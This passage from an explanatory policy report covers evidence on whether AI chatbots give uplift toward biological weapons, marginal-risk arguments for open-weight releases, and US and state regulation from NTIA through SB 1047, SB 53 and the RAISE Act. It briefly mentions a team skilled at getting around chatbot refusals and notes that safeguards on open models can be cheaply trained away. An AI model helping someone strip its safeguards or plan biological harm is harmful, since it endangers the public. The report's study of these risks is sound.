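Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on the third scenario, the destabilizing faction. Two of them knew little about biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, scored highest, with 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the chatbot. It had also finished late, so only four specialists scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.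 The wide spread in scores suggests that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each half, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, while the biologists used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

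Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could assemble the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants had up to five hours. Specialists who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

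People with GPT-4 did slightly better on accuracy and completeness, but did not finish faster, find the tasks easier or produce more original answers. The table shows these results beside RAND's.

| Comparison with the internet alone | Change in average score | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, both chatbots, 9-point scale | −0.22 | Not significant (p = 0.64) |
| RAND, chatbot A | +0.12 | Not significant (p = 0.87) |
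| RAND, chatbot B | −0.56 | Not significant (p = 0.25) |
| OpenAI, biologists' accuracy, 10-point scale | +0.88 | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI, students' accuracy | +0.25 | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI, biologists' completeness | +0.82 | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI, students' completeness | +0.41 | Not significant after correction |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

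The statistical correction matters in OpenAI's case because five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of these would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI therefore used a standard correction that divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons, which lowered it to 0.001. The company noted that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

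That correction makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss, which is a sensible trade in most research. But OpenAI pointed out that in a test meant to give early warning of a catastrophe, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. It also said that nobody knew how large an improvement would be dangerous, so even a clearly significant result would have been hard to interpret.

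### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

RAND's figures are complete enough to show what its result does and doesn't rule out. The report gives the difference between the groups, −0.22, and a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the exercise with new teams. For 12 teams, a range of 2.23 standard errors either side of the result gives the usual 95 percent confidence interval:

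standard error = 0.22 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.45 points

confidence interval = −0.22 ± (2.23 × 0.45) ≈ −1.2 to +0.8 points

The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. It also includes an improvement of 0.8 points, which would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, or from "untenable" to "problematic" on RAND's scale. The experiment is equally consistent with a chatbot making attackers noticeably better at planning and with it making them worse.

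An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the chatbots truly improved plans by half a point, an exercise of this size with the same standard error would find a significant difference only about one time in six. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem, saying that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points but that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger.

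The result still makes a very large benefit from these chatbots unlikely, which is evidence against the more alarming claims of 2023. But Mouton and colleagues went further, concluding that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of 2023's models. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated its findings, since the exercise tested only whether teams could produce a plan. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" is also too strong, because a trial that can detect only very large effects can't rule out a moderate one.

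Larger trials would help, but they are expensive, and everyone who takes part learns something about making biological weapons. OpenAI kept its sample small partly to limit that danger, and it ran background checks on all 100 participants.

Both studies compared chatbots with the internet, so neither directly measured the marginal risk of open release, which also requires comparing open models with closed ones. RAND did not test models that someone had fine-tuned or stripped of their safeguards, and its teams' complaints about refusals suggest that this could have mattered. The biologists in OpenAI's trial used a model without refusals and gained more than the students, but they also knew more biology, so the trial can't show which difference was responsible.

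Both studies also examined only information, not laboratory work. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily participants could find dangerous material online without AI. Since biological attacks are still rare, they thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the main obstacles. They added that this could change if more laboratories ran experiments for remote customers.

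The findings applied to the models of 2023 and soon became dated. Brent and McKelvey argued in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), that newer models could already guide motivated users.

### Small risks that add up

Better experiments would not answer the main objection to marginal risk, which concerns what happens over many releases. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and ten increasingly capable open models appear one after another. Each raises the yearly risk by 10 percent over the level its predecessor left:

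1.1 × 1.1 × … (ten times) = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The risk is now 2.6 in 1,000, more than double the original. Nobody decided to accept that increase, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added only a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommends that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before comparing each model with it. If the limit in this example were twice the starting risk, the first seven releases would pass and the eighth would fail.

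The choice of baseline can make the problem worse. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, once someone has released a dangerous model, the next equally dangerous one adds almost no marginal risk. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Such comparisons affect real releases. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the model with other open models, which performed about as well on a test of practical biological knowledge.

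*Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, makes the moral version of this objection. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but hardly when everyone's life is at stake. It also calls the approach anti-cooperative, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's objection.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raised a more practical problem. A company may weaken its safeguards because a rival has already done so, believing that total risk will stay the same. That belief is often false. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second careless company adds to them. One company lowering its standards could also prompt several others to do so at once.

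Defenders of marginal risk reply that the multiplication above assumes each model enables something its predecessors could not. If ten models have the same abilities, an attacker who already has one gains little from the other nine, and withholding the tenth gives up its benefits for almost no added safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also noted that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, though it accepted that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep".

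Defenses can also improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues made them a separate step. If each release raises the yearly risk by 10 percent and new defenses then cut it by 10 percent, the risk changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each time. After ten releases it is about 10 percent lower than at the start. But somebody has to build the defenses at that pace, and a developer that publishes a model cannot make sure anyone does.

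These replies work well against the idea that every risky model should be judged as if no others existed, but they don't answer the demand for a limit on total risk. The six-step framework also doesn't require the latest model as the baseline, since it allows comparisons with any reference point, including hypothetical ones. An assessment could report both the risk a model adds today and how far total risk has risen since a fixed date. Readers could use the first figure to judge whether withholding the model would help, and the second to judge whether the overall trend is tolerable.

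Some developers of open models have accepted part of the objection. In November 2026, Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organization Concordia AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, with the heaviest testing for models that exceed the closed frontier. They also warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and they want developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

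### NTIA advises monitoring

The US government adopted the idea of marginal risk in July 2024. The report on open weights that Biden's executive order had requested came from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The agency received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

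- It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

The last condition sets a baseline that moves as more models are released. NTIA chose it because nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction can affect only models that are not yet public. The agency saw that this approach could be abused, and warned that releasing an unsafe model was not wise just because equally unsafe ones existed. But it did not back the warning with a fixed numerical limit on total risk.

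On biological and other weapons of mass destruction, NTIA said that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet. That was firmer than the evidence allowed, because OpenAI had measured a small improvement that might or might not have been real, and RAND's exercise was too small to rule one out. Elsewhere NTIA was more careful, calling the difference between open models and other sources "unclear" and noting that an attacker would still need expertise and equipment to make anything. It also highlighted biological design tools, specialized AI models that can help create new organisms or DNA sequences. Unlike chatbots, which mostly repeat existing knowledge, these tools could produce new knowledge. Most were too small to meet the order's definition, but NTIA thought capable ones deserved attention whatever their size.

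The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor open weights for the time being rather than restrict them. Officials would support outside research, compel audits if appropriate, set indicators and thresholds for danger, and keep enough technical experts in government to interpret the results. If the risks grew, the government could limit access to particular kinds of model or take other measures.

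NTIA decided against immediate limits partly because they would put the benefits of open models for research, privacy and computer security at risk to prevent a harm that nobody had managed to measure. AI was also changing too quickly for the agency to predict whether the risks of open weights would outweigh the benefits.

The same uncertainty makes monitoring difficult. Researchers mostly study models after their release, and NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only once the dangerous model was public. It proposed watching the best closed models, because their abilities tend to reach open ones within months or years, and continuing to measure that delay. This could provide a useful warning only if officials can act before open models catch up. Writing a federal regulation often takes more than a year, which is longer than the UK's AI Security Institute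 estimated in 2026 that open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability.

Monitoring also depends on information from developers, but the reporting rule in Biden's order ended when Trump revoked the order, less than six months after NTIA published its advice.

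## The fight over SB 1047 and Washington's turn toward open models, 2024–2025

While the NTIA was advising Washington to keep watching open weights, California's legislature was preparing to regulate frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 9, his office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

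### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The altered Llama 2 in the 2023 hackathon had cost about $200 to make, so people who changed models in that way would have had no duties under the bill, though the original developer would have had to consider what they might do.

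The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill set no number for "mass" casualties.

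SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This was a marginal-risk test whose baseline excluded other covered models. A developer therefore could not justify a release by showing that a rival's frontier model already gave the same answers, which addressed part of the "boiling frog" problem. The developer could still point to a smaller model that fell below the bill's thresholds.

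Developers had duties at three stages:

- **Before training**, they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. They had to publish the plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.
- **Before release**, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.
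- **After release**, they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The safety plan had to explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards. This mattered a great deal for open-weight models, because their developers could not rely on refusals that anyone could train away.

California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, or 2 percent of the minimum financial loss that counted as critical harm. The attorney general could also seek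 damages and court orders, and victims kept their right to sue for negligence.

### Would it have banned open source?

The most damaging charge against SB 1047 was that it would end open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm the country's AI ecosystem and that its compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would not build on a model that its maker could delete. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a startup she founded. The AI Alliance, in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, asked how a developer could shut down a model that strangers had already downloaded.

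The final version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote on July 1 that this had always been the intention and that he had already amended the bill to say so. A month later Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that the draft's wording applied this limit to copies but not to original models. The final bill applied it to both.

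Li made a stronger argument against holding a model's original developer responsible for what others did with it. In an August letter from the House Science Committee (2024), its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, warned that developers would likely protect themselves by no longer releasing open models. Small companies and universities would suffer even though the bill didn't cover them, because they relied on models that bigger companies gave away. Lofgren cited the NTIA's report and Kapoor and colleagues' work on marginal risk as evidence that restriction was premature.

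A developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of the bill's rules, such as the duty to take reasonable care. But nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable when a company released a model that it couldn't recall and whose safeguards others could cheaply remove. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments, because they can't track the changes others make to their models. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, partly agreed. In his 2024 reply to Li in *Fortune*, he wrote that for open models much more advanced than existing ones, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise".

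SB 1047 would have allowed developers to release a model openly unless it posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm after people removed its safeguards. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no model trained with 10^26 operations was openly available at the time, so the bill would not have stopped any earlier release. How many later releases it would have stopped depended on how dangerous those models turned out to be, which the two sides disagreed about.

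### Startups, jail and the amendments

Andreessen Horowitz, which had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, warned that the bill would soon cover startups, many of which had raised well over $100 million. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, and a company that raises that much rarely spends it all on a single training run. The firm also wrote that three existing models exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, but it counted the computing used to train those models from scratch. The limit applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

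The firm compared the threshold to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison fails because of the cost test. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell to $5 million, the bill would no longer cover a model trained with that many. This would protect startups but weaken the bill as dangerous abilities became cheaper to produce.

Some objections did describe real faults in earlier drafts. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that the bill once covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some others, with no $100 million minimum. Wiener amended the bill again on August 15. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, the changes added the permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning and replaced the duty to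 give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a letter organized by Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and he was right about the law. Andreessen Horowitz objected more carefully that executives would have to swear to vague predictions about risk and might list every imaginable danger to be safe, making the statements uninformative.

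Wiener's letter was not entirely accurate either. It said the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the bill did not limit penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat until the August amendments, and even then the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

Lofgren wrote that companies would have to follow official safety guidance that did not yet exist. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that a co-sponsor told him both claims were wrong. The final bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance. Lofgren's broader point, that the science of testing models was immature, was fair. In January, for example, OpenAI could not say how large an uplift would be dangerous.

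### The case for the bill and the veto

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and said that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems capable of catastrophe. The professors pointed out that the bill required no license or official permission and did not make companies liable for every catastrophe regardless of fault. The largest developers had already promised to do much of the testing it called for. But the professors thought that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and that nobody should rely on voluntary promises from companies with so much money at stake.

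They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a developer may object even if its model is harmless, because audits, lawyers and published safety plans still cost money and a court might get the facts wrong. A better argument was that a legal duty would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Bengio added that companies should not "grade their own homework", but under the bill they would still have assessed their own models, with auditors checking whether they followed the rules.

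Makers of both open and closed models had reservations about the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had expressed concerns, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Google and OpenAI sold access to closed models and might have gained from a burden on open rivals, so their resistance is evidence against the theory that the bill was meant to protect companies like them. Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Employees at top AI firms supported the bill with less hesitation, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quoted their warning that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto gathered 228 signatures, with Berkeley professors listed first.

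Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. First, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. Second, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. His veto message did not mention open source.

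Newsom's first reason was a good one, and it suggests regulating more models, not fewer. His second applies better to ordinary harms than to catastrophic misuse. A hospital that uses AI to choose treatments is clearly a high-risk setting, but no regulator's list of sensitive uses would cover somebody planning an attack at home. Newsom agreed with Wiener that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

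### Models, uses or defenses

The arguments about thresholds reflected a disagreement over what the law should regulate. SB 1047 regulated models, while Andreessen Horowitz wanted the state to punish bad conduct and noted that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher and investor, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad* that builders of large models should not be liable when someone else misused them. He compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought lawmakers should regulate the bomb rather than the motor.

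The motor analogy works for most uses of AI but fails for the rare ones that matter here. A motor does little to make a bomb easier to build. A model that supplied most of the missing expertise for a biological weapon would be more like the explosive. Punishing the attacker afterward also wouldn't undo mass casualties, and Andreessen's 2023 appeal to existing criminal law has the same weakness. Fining developers would be little better, since a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company is worth. These objections justify acting before an attack, but they don't show that the model is the best place to intervene.

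Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who invests in AI infrastructure, said at a technology conference in October 2024 that lawmakers were trying to regulate an imagined future AI. He said they should first establish how using AI differs from using Google or the internet, and then write rules for that difference. He also thought regulators could apply their decades of experience with software to AI. Casado was essentially asking lawmakers to assess marginal risk, which was reasonable when the two controlled studies of chatbots and biological planning had found no significant uplift.

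But some evidence of catastrophic risk appears only once a catastrophe happens, and requiring proof before regulating rewards developers who do not look for it. SB 1047 both required tests and forbade some releases. Tests would supply the evidence Casado asked for, so his argument is much stronger against forbidding a release than against requiring tests.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They also argued that the main defenses against misuse should be outside the model, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a salesperson or a swindler, and the same email may serve both purposes. An email provider that sees thousands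 of identical messages, or a browser that recognizes a fraudulent website, is much better placed to stop the crime.

They call this approach resilience and contrast it with "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that restriction is hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it makes society depend on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. Resilience means strengthening defenses that work no matter who has the model, and helping defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They acknowledge that encouraging open models would make sense if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

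Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is vulnerable in two places when applied to mass harm. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly because they must answer to regulators and customers, but a terrorist group needs no one's approval. The argument also depends on defenses being available. Email filters were already in place when chatbots arrived, but no country can vaccinate its population against a virus nobody has seen. The argument is stronger where an attacker must still pass a checkpoint, such as a company that makes DNA to order.

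### DeepSeek-R1 and the China argument

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. R1 performed about as well on many mathematics and programming tests as OpenAI's o1, a closed model released only months earlier. Anyone could download and alter R1 under a permissive license. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that leading models might need fewer of its chips.

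R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, without earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips. V3 used 37 billion weights for each piece of text it processed and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures by six:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

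That is about one thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold, and R1's extra training was small by comparison. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, it would not have covered R1, one of the most capable open models in the world. Four months after his veto, Newsom's warning about relying on size and cost looked sound.

Opponents of restriction had warned about China before R1 appeared. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its August letter that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time for new burdens. R1 supported two separate claims. The first, about safety, was that stopping an American company from publishing a model does little to keep its capabilities from terrorists if a Chinese company will publish an equivalent anyway. The second, about influence, was that if American companies withhold their weights, programmers around the world will build on Chinese models and Chinese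 firms will set the standards.

The safety claim depends on an equivalent model existing. R1 showed that a Chinese developer could approach the American frontier in general reasoning, but it did not show that R1 could help anyone make a weapon. Nor does one release prove that Chinese companies will publish every later model, including any with dangerous abilities. American policy also affected how fast they could catch up. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export rules, and that January Amodei argued for tightening those rules in response. He thought DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. If so, restriction could still gain some time, though not much.

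The claim about influence concerns national power, and it could be true even if open models were dangerous. Both countries would then have reason to agree on limits, but each would still be tempted to publish while waiting for the other.

R1 changed minds inside the industry too. At the end of January, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy, though he said not everyone at the company agreed. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August.

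### Washington chooses open models

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's attitude at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He suggested that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

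In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which explicitly supported open models. It argued that startups could build on them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies with sensitive data could run them privately, and that academic research needed them. It also said they had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. The government would make computing power easier for startups and researchers to obtain, and would encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

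The NTIA had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier because it lacked evidence to justify restrictions. The action plan went further and made the spread of American open models a national goal. Sriram Krishnan, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner whom Buterin had consulted in 2023, was by then a White House AI adviser.

The plan addressed catastrophic misuse by calling for federal experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also proposed that institutions with federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. In effect, the administration combined open release with testing and resilience, but it did not say what should happen if the tests found that an American open model was dangerous.

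### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and Wiener used its ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with provisions close to California's.

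| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework |
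| Can the law forbid a release as too dangerous? | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, 30 percent if repeated | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million if repeated |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws define a catastrophe more precisely than SB 1047 did. New York's law sets the threshold at one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Neither law treats open weights differently from closed ones. A company can publish a model's weights if it discloses how it assessed the risks, even if readers find the assessment alarming.

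SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York opened its registration website on November 10, and OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to be among the companies that must register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Hochul said New York could also require an AI "kill switch", an idea that had drawn strong opposition in SB 1047 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Illinois has passed its own law, which takes effect in 2027.

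Some people who would oppose stricter rules support disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also appeals to people who want evidence before restriction. But the public will see only part of that evidence, because New York exempts companies' incident reports from its public-records law. Both laws also set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so they would have missed V3 and R1, as SB 1047 would have.

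Some in Washington wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not by itself repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

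### Money in politics

During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that helped Californians write to their representatives against the bill. The industry soon put far more money into politics. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favor light, national rules for AI. Meta created separate committees and committed tens of millions of dollars to them, mainly for state elections.

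Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, organized a rival network called Public First to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group, about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. The committee said it opposed him because of his approach to AI, but an early advertisement attacked him over work that his former employer, the software company Palantir, had done for immigration authorities.

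## Does AI help people make biological weapons? Evidence from 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but neither law estimates the biological risk. Critics have a strong factual argument that this risk is small. Papers, textbooks and genetic sequences have been public for decades, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare and usually fail. Critics argue that the main obstacle has always been the tacit knowledge needed to grow, handle and spread a dangerous organism, not access to information.

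Until 2025, almost all the public evidence on this question came from history and from exercises in which people wrote plans. Researchers then began comparing models with working virologists and testing beginners in real laboratories.

### What stopped earlier attackers

A manual can tell a beginner to throw away cells that look unhealthy, but learning to recognize them takes practice. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, is the usual example of a group that lacked such know-how. It had money, laboratories and a biologist with graduate training in virology, and spent several years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons. Members tried repeatedly to spread a bacterial toxin, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbors complained about the smell, but there is no record of anyone falling ill. The anthrax was a harmless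 strain that veterinarians use in vaccines. The group produced and spread the material badly because it lacked skill, but its use of a harmless strain looks more like a mistake that a competent adviser would have caught.

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of staff and decades of state money, which Aum lacked, yet it still struggled to transfer its own methods between sites. When it set up anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, written instructions were not enough, so planners had to bring in experienced people from older sites. Even then, the new team needed years to get the process working. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed veterans of the program, concluded that much of the relevant knowledge belongs to teams and disappears when they break up. The comparison has limits, because the Soviet military wanted large quantities of stable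 material for its weapons, while someone trying to start an epidemic would need far less.

Other attackers have had little more success than Aum. In 1984, followers of an Indian guru contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town, sickening 751 people but killing none. The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in October 2001 killed five people (CTC Sentinel, 2026). The FBI concluded that an Army biodefense scientist had sent them, though the suspect died before trial. If that is right, one of the country's best-trained specialists carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

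Lack of skill can't fully explain this record. Transformer points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, and almost none of these people ever attack anyone. Most people who have the skill don't want to use it this way. That is reassuring about experts, but it increases the importance of people who want to cause mass harm and don't know how. Whether AI could teach them depends on how hard the missing skills are to learn.

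In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics lump together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, which tests new models for developers. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt one to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the easier skills, and they note that American colleges awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

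Those students had teachers, working equipment and legal supplies, which someone acting in secret would have to do without. Nobody can responsibly publish proof of the claim about the simplest route. Still, breaking the barrier into parts is useful because researchers can then measure whether AI helps beginners with the parts that take weeks, the parts that take years, or neither.

### Models against virologists

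Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure knowledge that textbooks leave out. Its 322 questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, and they often include a photograph of the result. Each question offers several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues. They averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists.

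This weakened the critics' argument a little. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is expert judgment that nobody has written down clearly, and a model can apparently learn much of it. But experts wrote the questions in exact terms and included the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed often doesn't know which details are relevant, and written tests don't measure manual skill.

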